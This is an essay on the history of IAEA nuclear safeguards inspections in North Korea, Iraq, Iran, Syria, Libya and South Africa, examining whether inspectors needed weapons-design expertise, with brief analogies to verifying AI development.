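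North Korea refused access to both places, saying that they were military sites and objecting that the agency was using information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a strong position because the inconsistencies came from material that North Korea had handed over itself, so the agency did not have to rest its case on foreign intelligence, which North Korea could dismiss as hostile.

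On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for special access to the two sites. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not claim that North Korea had a bomb or say how much plutonium was missing.

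The agency could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. Albright inferred from American intelligence and the inspections that North Korea might have separated between 6 and 13 kg. The best chance of finding out came in 1994, when the reactor was due for refuelling. The agency wanted to take a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core, since their isotopes would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, or was a replacement. North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly, with a machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and offered samples only after the rods were in the storage pond. By then nobody could tell which part of the core each rod came from, so the isotopes, which North Korea could not change, were much less useful.

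Within a few months of receiving the declaration, the inspectors had shown that it was false. The North Koreans knew their plant far better than any visitor, yet they gave up samples that contradicted their declaration, perhaps because they didn't know how much a laboratory could learn from a smear of residue. A state that had studied the agency's methods could have refused earlier, cleaned more thoroughly or invented a better story, so the case is weaker evidence of what inspectors can do against a well-prepared opponent.

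### The Additional Protocol

The agency had found a reason to look in a particular building and then had trouble getting in. It formally had the right to demand a special inspection, but Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it has effectively given up this right by hardly ever using it. Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, counts only two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, and the agency has preferred informal visits that both sides can describe as voluntary.

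The Additional Protocol of 1997 made wider access a routine part of inspection. Besides its nuclear material, a state that adopts it must declare its uranium mines, the companies that make parts for centrifuges, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, its exports of specialised equipment, and research on making or processing nuclear fuel, even when the work uses no nuclear material. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but they need give only two when they are already at a nuclear site and ask to enter another building there. They can also take swipe samples wherever they go.

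This gives inspectors more statements to compare. If a country reports no centrifuge work but imports the special steel that centrifuges need, or if a building on a nuclear site uses much more electricity than its declared purpose requires, inspectors can ask to see the steel or the building. They need to know what a centrifuge programme buys and what its buildings look like, but people can learn this specialised knowledge from the nuclear industry without any contact with weapons.

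The agency's conclusions about a state depend on what it has been able to check. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's safeguards statement for 2025, says that 138 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it concluded this only for declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material and activities. It drew the same narrower conclusion for 32 states that had a full agreement but no protocol. It drew no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, whose agreements still contain an old exemption that limits what the agency can check.

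### How much work this takes

The agency's field checks in 2025 covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to its statement for that year. That is an average of about two checks per place. In 2024 it made slightly more checks at slightly fewer places, according to the IAEA's summary. The number varies widely by site, since a big reprocessing plant needs inspectors almost constantly and a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium does not. Two visits a year could not meet a one-month goal without seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. Xinhua reports that the agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

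Inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so fewer than 40 were in the field worldwide on an average day. The agency's verification budget of about $150 million in 2022 comes to around $50,000 for each field check, including the laboratories, equipment and staff in Vienna. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that the agency could not keep taking on new duties with a budget that had not grown in real terms for ten years. When money is short, the agency has to choose between measuring declared material more accurately and searching for undeclared sites. The office thought the search probably mattered more, but added that if checks at declared plants became too weak, stealing material from them would become attractive again.

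### Why the inspectors did not need bomb designs

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so an inspector who can account for it does not need to know what anyone plans to do with it. Even a new warhead design would need several kilograms. New ways of making the material matter less than the consultants of 1946 feared, because any enrichment process produces enriched uranium, and a laboratory can detect a particle of it on a cloth wiped over a surface without knowing what kind of machine made it. The consultants' worry still applies to finding the plant, and inspectors have missed undeclared plants.

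The material is also scarce and slow to make, which gives inspectors time and keeps the number of places to watch manageable. American intelligence noticed the small reactor at Yongbyon while it was under construction in the early or middle 1980s. It started running in 1986, and Albright estimated that it could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. The press reported the suspected separation plant in 1989. Inspectors whose work takes months can keep up with a programme this slow. People who propose counting AI chips in a similar way are assuming that the chips are hard enough to make and hide for this to work.

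The traces are useful because the people under inspection cannot easily alter them. Changing the americium content of a plutonium sample is harder than forging a logbook, because someone has to purify the plutonium again, which creates new americium-rich waste that has to go somewhere. Mixing old and new material can make the traces harder to interpret, and North Korea used this as an excuse. But a false account must fit the product, the waste, the glove boxes and the reactor's history all at once, and North Korea's did not.

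The inspectors were experts in accounting, chemistry and measurement. In South Africa, Kelley writes, tracing the nuclear material was complicated but well within the abilities of the agency's accountants, while checking what had happened to the weapons was not. In North Korea, laboratories outside the country could measure plutonium better than the people who had made the declaration apparently expected. This advantage was in a single skill, and the agency did not need to have all of that skill in Vienna, since it could send a cloth to a laboratory in another country with decades of experience analyzing such samples.

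## What have inspectors missed, and would more expertise have helped?

The methods that exposed North Korea's false declaration only work if inspectors have something to sample. In the IAEA's best-known failures, inspectors had nothing to sample because the secret work took place at sites they didn't know about. Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya all hid nuclear activities from the agency while its inspectors routinely visited other sites in the same country. Each time, someone outside the agency knew about at least part of the hidden work before the agency did.

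The table compares the cases by the four kinds of technical parity: building, recognising, measuring and knowing where to look.

| Case | Who found it, and how | What the agency lacked | Would the ability to build a bomb have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | American intelligence knew of some sites. Defectors, and inspectors with special powers, revealed much of the rest after the Gulf War | Knowing where to look, and some skill in recognising centrifuge purchases | Very little. The United States could build bombs and still missed much of the programme |
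| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | An exile group announced it, and American intelligence was already watching | Knowing where to look | No, though centrifuge specialists were useful after the discovery |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israeli intelligence, reportedly from photographs taken inside the building | Knowing where to look, and later access | No |
| Libya's centrifuges, 2003 | American and British intelligence, with sources in the smuggling network | Knowing where to look, and knowledge of the trade | No |
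| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Knowing where to look | No |

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted full treaty safeguards in the early 1970s and had declared three facilities by the time of the Gulf War. On the third night of the air campaign in January 1991, American aircraft bombed a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim that was also a major producer of yellowcake, or refined uranium ore. Kelley writes that American intelligence knew about the uranium but the IAEA did not.

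Training the inspectors in bomb design would not have helped them find the yellowcake plant at Al Qaim, because their job was to check the material that Iraq had declared. Safeguards did not normally include searching for undeclared plants. The basic agreement did not even require Iraq to open a yellowcake plant to inspectors, since full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. At Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site.

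Someone who understood weapons programmes might have wondered about those buildings, but would have had no routine right to enter them. American analysts also did poorly, although their country knew the most about bombs. Iraq's largest enrichment effort separated uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had developed for its own bomb in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. The analysts were watching for centrifuges and did not realise Iraq was using electromagnets until a defector told them after the Gulf War. A guardian that knows only the latest ways of developing AI could similarly overlook an older, less efficient one.

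Some of the programme was hardly secret. Kelley says that much of what the United States knew had appeared in newspapers and other publications, and that the European press often discussed Iraq's centrifuge work. The agency had no centrifuge specialists and was not following the story. Centrifuge expertise would have helped, but people could learn it at a company that enriches uranium for power stations. Inspectors would also have needed permission to ask questions on the basis of a newspaper article.

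### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz, south of Tehran. The Natanz site was an enrichment plant. Iran had not clearly broken the rules by keeping the construction secret. Under the rule it then followed, a state normally had to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A newer version of the rule requires the design as soon as the state decides to build.

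Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and saw surprisingly advanced centrifuges. Iran said it had developed them with computer simulations and tests that used no uranium. The agency's enrichment specialists did not believe that anyone could have got so far without running uranium gas through the machines, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges with the gas at a workshop in Tehran. By then, wipe samples from the workshop had also revealed undeclared enriched uranium.

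Expertise made the specialists' judgement possible, and the agency probably could not have made it in 1990. Kelley credits the agency's later skill with centrifuges to the experience it gained in Iraq. But the specialists could use their knowledge only once they were in front of the machines, and the agency had learned where to go from a press conference.

In September 2009, Iran disclosed Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, in a short letter to the agency. A few days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been following the project. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) notes that the news surprised Russia. Russia had built far more enrichment plants than Iran, and its engineers were working at the Iranian power station at Bushehr.

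More access to centrifuge workshops might have helped, because an inspector who can count the machines leaving a workshop can notice if some never arrive at a declared plant. Iran allowed wider inspections from December 2003 to February 2006, while it provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, and then stopped. Inspectors lacked a count of machines, which takes little knowledge of weapons to make.

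### Syria and Libya

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The following April the United States published its evidence, including photographs from inside the building, which it identified as a nearly finished reactor like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, complained that the agency should have received this information earlier. His inspectors were among the few outsiders who knew Yongbyon well, so they would have been well placed to recognise a copy if they had seen the photographs.

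Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused the agency's requests to return. The agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The laboratories had done their work well, and the three-year delay came mostly from Syria's refusal to let inspectors collect more evidence.

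Libya's programme was even harder to find by ordinary inspection, because much of the equipment was in boxes and unused centrifuges leave no enriched uranium to find. Libya was buying the centrifuges from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped build Pakistan's enrichment programme. American and British agents followed the network, and in October 2003 their governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Two months later Libya announced that it was giving up the programme, which according to Kelley was failing anyway.

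Kelley says that Western intelligence services knew a lot about Libya's dealings with Khan's network. Yet they too were surprised to learn that Libya had received drawings and instructions for a bomb. Sources inside the smuggling ring had told them much more than the inspectors knew, but not everything.

For Libya, the useful expertise was commercial. People who know which companies make special steel, pumps and motors can tell when a buyer's story is odd. The IAEA later set up a small unit to study nuclear trade, and some companies now pass on suspicious enquiries. A body watching AI could ask chip sellers to do the same, but they would need some reason to cooperate.

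### The right that went unused

The agency could have demanded a special inspection of the Syrian site. In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, its board had confirmed that this right covered undeclared locations. But North Korea is still the only unwilling state to have received such a demand. Romania also had a special inspection, but its new government wanted the previous regime's secret work investigated.

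One of Kelley's general lessons is that inspectors who give up their rights find them hard to recover. He also understands why the IAEA hesitates to make demands, which can cause crises like the long confrontation over Iran.

In Syria's case there were reasons for caution. Syria might have refused a formal demand as it had refused informal requests. The agency's next step would have been the Security Council, where a friendly permanent member could block any penalty, and the agency could easily have ended up weaker. On the other hand, a government that never expects a formal demand can refuse informal requests with little risk, and by 2011 three years had passed since the only visit. I don't think either view is obviously right, but the disagreement is about how governments react to pressure, and more weapons expertise at the agency would not settle it.

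### Evidence from other people

After 1991 the agency relied less on what its own inspectors saw. Hibbs describes how information from others slowly became central to its work over two decades. Most of this information is public, such as trade records, scientific papers and news reports. Commercial satellites also added a great deal. In the early 1990s the agency could buy only blurry images of Iraq, which Kelley says were good enough for orientation. It now buys thousands of sharper images every year.

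The agency began to plan its inspections country by country, using everything it knew about each one, instead of applying the same routine everywhere. Hibbs gives two reasons for the change. Governments had proved willing to risk getting caught, and they had refused to give the agency a budget that kept up with the growth of nuclear activity worldwide. The new approach suited a tight budget because reading about a country costs less than visiting it.

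The most sensitive information comes from intelligence services, which decide what to share and in what form. Hibbs explains that a government will usually degrade a photograph before sharing it, to hide how it was taken, which makes it harder to authenticate. In Iraq in the 1990s, the United States sometimes showed inspectors secret satellite pictures without letting them keep copies. It also gave them line drawings of sites, with building numbers that American analysts had made up. Kelley recalls that the Iraqis adopted these numbers in their answers. When inspectors later obtained documents that used Iraq's own numbering, the Iraqis refused to explain how the two systems matched, and the inspectors spent a lot of effort trying to work it out.

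A government may also pass on wrong information, by mistake or on purpose. One tip in Iraq was about a nuclear reactor supposedly hidden under a housing complex. French military divers searched the Tigris for the pipes that would have supplied its cooling water and found nothing. In 2012 someone leaked an allegedly Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield to the Associated Press, which said its sources came from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the document and argued internally about whether it was genuine.

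Judging whether a weapons document is forged does take knowledge of weapons, since a forger's mistakes may be in the physics. This is the one part of the search for secret programmes where a bomb designer on the staff has an obvious use. But that expertise doesn't answer political objections. Russian diplomats complained that "information-driven" safeguards were really "intelligence-driven", and Iran said that Western countries wanted to use the agency to enter other states' national security domain. An AI inspectorate that depended on tips from a few governments, or from rival companies, would hear similar complaints.

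The agency protects itself best by checking tips with its own methods. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium. The agency could then question Iran about the agency's own results, as it had questioned North Korea, without having to vouch for Israel's claim.

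### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In the months before the American-led invasion of Iraq, the intelligence services said Iraq had a nuclear programme. The inspectors said they could not find one, and it turned out that none existed.

Inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. By then the American government believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Part of the evidence was a set of letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA received copies in February 2003 and soon concluded that they were forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, a mistake that anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could have caught.

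The other main piece of evidence took more technical skill to assess. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA argued were for centrifuges. Inspectors examined the factories, designs and purchasing records, and concluded that the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy had reached much the same view. The American government had more of the necessary expertise than the IAEA, but its overall assessment went against its own specialists.

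Inspectors also looked for signs of unreported activities. Kelley says that sampling Iraq's rivers and other waterways gave good evidence that the country was not secretly producing plutonium. Early in 2003 inspectors obtained a huge amount of data from Iraqi trading companies, which he says helped to refute the intelligence claims, though not in time to prevent the war. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

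The intelligence services had reasons to expect the worst, since they had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and no longer had inspectors' reports to correct them after 1998. The inspectors had advantages they rarely have elsewhere: Security Council powers to go anywhere, more than a decade of records, and an Iraqi government that had begun to cooperate extensively to avoid an invasion. The case is good evidence that inspectors with modest skills and full access can outperform highly skilled analysts working from a distance, but weaker evidence of how inspectors would do with ordinary powers.

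### Iran since June 2025

Events in Iran in 2025 showed how quickly inspectors can lose their knowledge of a nuclear programme. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and then withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

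Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. By the IAEA's report of 4 June 2026, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station in recent months. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped damage in the 2025 attacks. Three of those were at Bushehr, and Iran was keeping inspectors out of the other ten as well as the damaged ones.

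The agency told its board that it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile or centrifuge stock, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel. The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. The IAEA (2026) had warned in February that the longer it went without checking, the greater the risk that it could no longer give any assurance about the material.

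Early in 2026, the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to go in, and Iran replied that the complex had suffered an illegal military attack. Satellite images can give inspectors a reason to ask for access, but they cannot show what a vehicle is carrying.

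According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Iran told the agency in 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, proposed gradual steps toward a return to normal inspections.

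Iran objects that inspections have become dangerous to it. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and military action did follow the agency's findings in 2025 and 2026. When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would protect confidential information. In late November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

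The agency replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and Western governments agree. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Whoever is right about the law, a government that thinks an inspector's report might be used to choose bombing targets has a strong motive to keep inspectors out, however much the inspectors know.

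On 9 September 2026 the agency's board used its strongest remedy, voting 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) connects the decision to uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, so wipe samples and laboratory analysis had again contributed. But Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any sanctions, which is why AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) calls it largely symbolic.

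If inspectors return, they can weigh and measure whatever uranium Iran shows them, though they may have trouble interpreting a shortfall because some of the material could be under rubble. The centrifuges are a worse problem. Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) says it will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and parts Iran has made since. Inspectors can learn to recognise a centrifuge in a few weeks, but more training would not let them count the ones that left workshops while the cameras were gone.

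## When did inspections need weapon designers?

The IAEA has investigated a state's work on the bomb itself, as well as its uranium and plutonium, in three main cases: Iraq from 1991, South Africa in 1993 and Libya in 2004. Kelley extends his point about South Africa to all three, arguing that the agency's own staff could account for the nuclear material, but that it needed people from states with nuclear weapons to judge the weapons work.

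Kelley is not a neutral witness, because he is partly describing the value of his own job. He is an American weapon engineer, and the agency relied on him alone for the weapons question in South Africa and on him and one colleague in Libya. The agency's reports to its board mostly agree with his account of Libya. His account of South Africa is harder to check because the agency lost most of its records.

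### Why the agency keeps no bomb designers

The first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid the five nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else make a bomb, and forbid the other members to accept such help. *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Chalmers, 2015) calls information "proliferative" if a nuclear-weapon state could not pass it to other states without breaking these articles. The IAEA's inspectors typically include nationals of more than a hundred states without nuclear weapons. According to Kelley, spreading weapon designs would also violate the IAEA's statute.

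The agency therefore can't train its inspectors in weapon design. It also doesn't formally vet its staff, so it has no reliable way to decide whom to trust with a secret. It needs someone who learned about weapons in one of the five nuclear-weapon states before joining and who still has a security clearance there. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) recalls that he was the agency's only such employee when South Africa asked for inspectors in 1993.

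### Iraq, 1991–1995

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and talk to anyone. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. For the nuclear work, the IAEA set up an Action Team that reported only to the agency's director general and the Security Council.

Staff from the agency's safeguards department did the work they already knew how to do. They traced the material Iraq had declared before the war at three facilities, which bombing had destroyed, and then measured tonnes of nuclear material that Iraq had imported or produced in secret.

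For the rest, the team relied on outsiders. Many of the early inspectors came from the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapon laboratories, and had training in weapon technology and intelligence analysis. The agency had no centrifuge specialists of its own, so most came from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the partners in the enrichment company Urenco. These specialists had been following Iraq's purchases for several years and looked for particular machines by serial number.

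Kelley estimates that inspections took roughly 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting UN staff who supplied vehicles, radios, medics and housing. That is about 600 a year, or 4% of the days the agency's inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023. He does not say how many of the 3,000 days weapon specialists worked. The total presumably includes accountants, centrifuge engineers and Arabic speakers, so it is a poor guide to how much bomb expertise the job needed.

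Inspectors in Iraq decided that a site called Al Atheer had contributed to weapon development, and they destroyed it in 1992. A former inspector recalls that Iraq acknowledged the site's role only in 1995, in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

It is hard to know how much of that judgement came from weapons expertise, because by then the team also had Iraqi documents. In September 1991 it had raided two office buildings that American intelligence had identified. Iraq took back some of the papers found there, but the team had quickly got two Arabic progress reports on the weapon programme out of the country. According to Kelley, these reports guided the inspections for years.

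One of the former inspectors in the PNNL conversations remembers a centrifuge design that some of the world's best enrichment experts could not understand. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and he did so "in five minutes". The inspector thinks that with the right Iraqis available from the start, four years of work on the centrifuge programme could have taken four months. This is a guess made long afterwards, but the other former inspector in the conversation agreed with it.

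The same interviews showed that Iraq's written reports had sometimes exaggerated the programme's progress. In another case, the inspectors did not believe that two Iraqi teams with related jobs had never worked together. They eventually put both teams at one table and saw that the teams hated each other.

### South Africa, 1993

South Africa had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, and had secretly taken them apart by 1991. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted this and invited the IAEA to check. By then, according to a recollection published by PNNL, the South Africans had melted the bomb uranium into ingots and put it in a safe. Inspectors could easily measure the ingots, but also had to find out whether the enrichment plants had produced more uranium than South Africa was showing them.

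About a dozen people worked on that question, going through records and measuring uranium compounds. Kelley says the uranium work took hundreds of person-days, and that the agency was still characterising some of the waste in 2012. His own inspection of the weapons work took about 30 person-days. Other staff helped him examine the sites and equipment, but only he looked at the designs.

His task was to judge whether South Africa's account of its weapons fitted the uranium figures. Without him, the agency could have checked whether all the uranium was there, but not whether the account of the devices made technical sense. Flaws in that account might have pointed to work that South Africa was hiding.

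Thirty days was enough partly because South Africa wanted the inspection to succeed. It agreed to every visit the agency requested, though the two sides had settled in advance that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers, who might have been prosecuted if identified, or ask about the military's delivery systems. Inspectors drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. The same job would have taken much longer in a country trying to hide its weapons work.

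### Libya, 2004

Libya said it had received its bomb documents in late 2001 or early 2002 and had done nothing with them. In January 2004, the IAEA sent two weapon engineers, Kelley and a Frenchman who led the agency's Iraq office, to check the claim. They spent about 30 person-days in the field.

They had only one day with the drawings before handing them over. Their governments' secrecy rules barred them from saying whether the drawings were accurate, so they said publicly only that the drawings were consistent with a nuclear weapon and that the agency could not work out whether it would function. People without a clearance had to rely on their judgment.

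The day still helped the two engineers work out what equipment and facilities Libya would need to build the device, such as machine tools and plants that handle explosives. They then looked for these at sites they chose with the Libyan research board that had run the programme, including universities, missile factories, and explosives and rocket fuel plants. Kelley counts about 20 sites. The IAEA's May 2004 report listed 18 for January and 11 for April, including one repeat and several parts of the same complex. Some of the April sites came from a close reading of what Libya had declared about its missiles.

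None of these places had equipment dedicated to making weapon components, though some had machines that could have supported such work. In its final report on the case, in September 2008, the IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make the components and found no sign that it had tried.

Making the list required knowledge of the design, but using it depended less on that knowledge. An inspector who had never seen the drawings could have searched for most of the equipment, provided the list contained no secrets. In Libya the same two people did both jobs, so nobody tested whether the jobs could be separated. If they can, a few experts who understand a dangerous technology could write a similar list for a less capable AI guardian.

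The engineers' expertise did not tell them whether Libya had shown them everything. The IAEA wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove Libya's statement that it had no other weapon documents. No government briefed the two engineers on Libya before they went. Kelley says they noticed that everything Libya had declared was within about 100 km of Tripoli, but they had no information pointing elsewhere. (The IAEA's list does include a uranium store at Sabha, far to the south in the Sahara.)

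In the end, the IAEA found only that Libya's statements about the weapon documents were "not inconsistent" with the agency's own findings. It uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it. It reserves "consistent" for statements it has been able to check properly, such as Libya's account of some of its later centrifuge purchases. Because the agency could check shipping papers and uranium particles, it was more confident about the centrifuges than about whether Libyan engineers had ever studied the drawings.

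The documents do not support Kelley's claim that Libya never provided any of the political documents the inspectors asked for. The IAEA reported in 2004 that it had received the government orders setting up several research institutes, and by 2008 Libya had also given it details of its payments to the smuggling network. Kelley may have meant other documents, or only those requested during his own visits.

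### Who could keep the drawings

The agency did not want the Libyan drawings. It had no procedures for protecting them, and Kelley describes its understanding of security as primitive. The director general first wanted inspectors to destroy them in Libya, but then recognised that they were legal evidence and agreed that they should go to the United States and Britain while remaining the agency's property. Even the American mission to the IAEA in Vienna could not lawfully store them, so the American share had to go to the Department of Energy.

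Nuclear-weapon states can also be careless with secrets. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army team released a draft of Iraq's declaration to the Action Team that contained sensitive information on bomb design. The agency's Iraq office noticed, but Kelley says it is unclear how many people had already seen or copied the draft.

Locking up one set of drawings also protects less when other copies exist. The IAEA learned that members of the Khan network had substantial information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it on computers. It found electronic copies especially worrying because they are easy to use and pass on.

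### Dam builders and fire officers

Many of the questions in Iraq had nothing to do with bombs. Rumours suggested that the Badush Dam, then under construction near Mosul, was a cover for nuclear work nearby. Nobody on the Action Team knew how to build a dam, so a consultant from the US Bureau of Reclamation joined an inspection and found nothing suspicious.

In 2002, while Iraq was keeping inspectors out, sources claimed that it had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul with nuclear equipment. The station pumped cold water from the bottom of a reservoir up to a hilltop pool at night, then let it run down through turbines when demand for electricity was high. Satellite heat images showed that the hilltop pool was cold while the surface of the main reservoir was warm from the summer sun, so the station was evidently still pumping water and making electricity. An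 analyst who knew only reactors might not have thought to compare the two temperatures.

Safety reports also helped inspectors map the whole Iraqi nuclear programme, because its safety department had to provide firefighting at every site. Tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and purchase orders showed how Iraq had bought its equipment, and most of these pages were in English or other Western languages. When inspectors searched Iraqi trading companies in early 2003, French forensic specialists showed them how to make two exact copies of each computer drive. The inspectors took one copy and left the other with the Iraqis under seal. A digital fingerprint of each drive would reveal any later change by either side.

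Inspectors with narrow backgrounds could miss things. In 2002, the Action Team asked Germany for "physicists", and most applicants were young specialists in high-energy physics with no experience of engineering or weapons. Kelley blames both the agency's badly worded request and Germany's handling of it. In Libya, he and his French colleague visited what he calls a biological weapon plant and could tell that it was not nuclear, but not what it was for. In 1999 and 2000, American nuclear specialists established that an underground complex in North Korea was not a reactor, but a team with wider experience might have found out what it was.

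Customs officers also had difficulty recognising nuclear equipment. A company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya out of ordinary metal, and exporters shipped them as common machine parts with false papers. Malaysian officials were not trained to recognise them. The IAEA missed them too, because its work in Malaysia covered nuclear material and these parts contained none.

### What the agency forgot

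The agency knows less about the South African inspection now than it did in 1993. The director general did not want other governments to control the findings, as he felt they had in Iraq, so he ordered the team to keep all its records in Vienna. Diplomats invited team members to dinner hoping to learn more, but the inspectors gave everything to their team leader, who had it locked away. By 2004 almost none of it could be found. Some of the files turned up in 2008, but according to Kelley a clerk destroyed them the following year.

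Summaries survive, such as *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), which the agency published in its bulletin. But a new inspector would also need to know where the team went each day, what it asked and which answers turned out to be wrong. All the inspectors who went to South Africa have retired, and many have died. Kelley thinks the weapons records from Libya probably can't be recovered either.

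The Iraq records survived in much better shape. The Action Team sent its daily reports and photographs to UNSCOM in New York, which routinely passed them to the five permanent members of the Security Council. This gave the agency less control over its findings than it had in South Africa, but it meant there were always copies outside Vienna. The team's last leader also had as many records as possible digitised, including about 15,000 photographs and 50,000 telexes.

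Even in Iraq, the inspectors destroyed some evidence themselves. UNSCOM thought in 1991 that the work might be over in 90 days, and the Action Team feared having to leave before it had made everything harmless. It broke up centrifuge parts before anyone had examined them properly, and blew up buildings before learning what had happened inside. When inspectors later asked about one of these buildings, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was because they had blown it up.

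In missile factories in Libya, the inspectors found furnaces that a weapons programme could have adapted. The agency's safeguards department listed the factories for further inspection, then removed them almost at once because they did not process nuclear material.

The states that lend experts can lose expertise too. Kelley returned to the Los Alamos weapon laboratory and in 1995 tried to interest agencies in Washington in a history of the Iraqi programme, but they thought the programme was dead. By 2002 the analysts who had known Iraq best had moved on, and their replacements often recycled intelligence from the 1980s, including suspicions that inspectors had resolved ten years earlier. This may help explain why American claims about Iraq were so wrong, though the decision to go to war had other causes.

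### What borrowing experts cost

Work on the weapons questions in South Africa and Libya took about 60 person-days in the field in total. That was not much, but the people who did it had to come from a few governments, which had their own reasons for wanting to know what the inspectors found.

The inspections in Iraq relied heavily on Americans. One of the Action Team's two deputy leaders was always an American, and from 1992 to 2004 that deputy, at one point Kelley, was always on loan from a US national laboratory and the intelligence community. Before entering Iraq, inspectors flew to Bahrain, where intelligence officers from several Western countries briefed them for several days. They returned there afterwards to report what they had seen. Americans made up about 90% of the teams that raided the two office buildings. The United States had also offered to send its nuclear emergency force,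 which had several hundred people on call. The offer came to nothing, partly because the force was too large and partly because a team drawn only from the country that had led the war would not have been credible.

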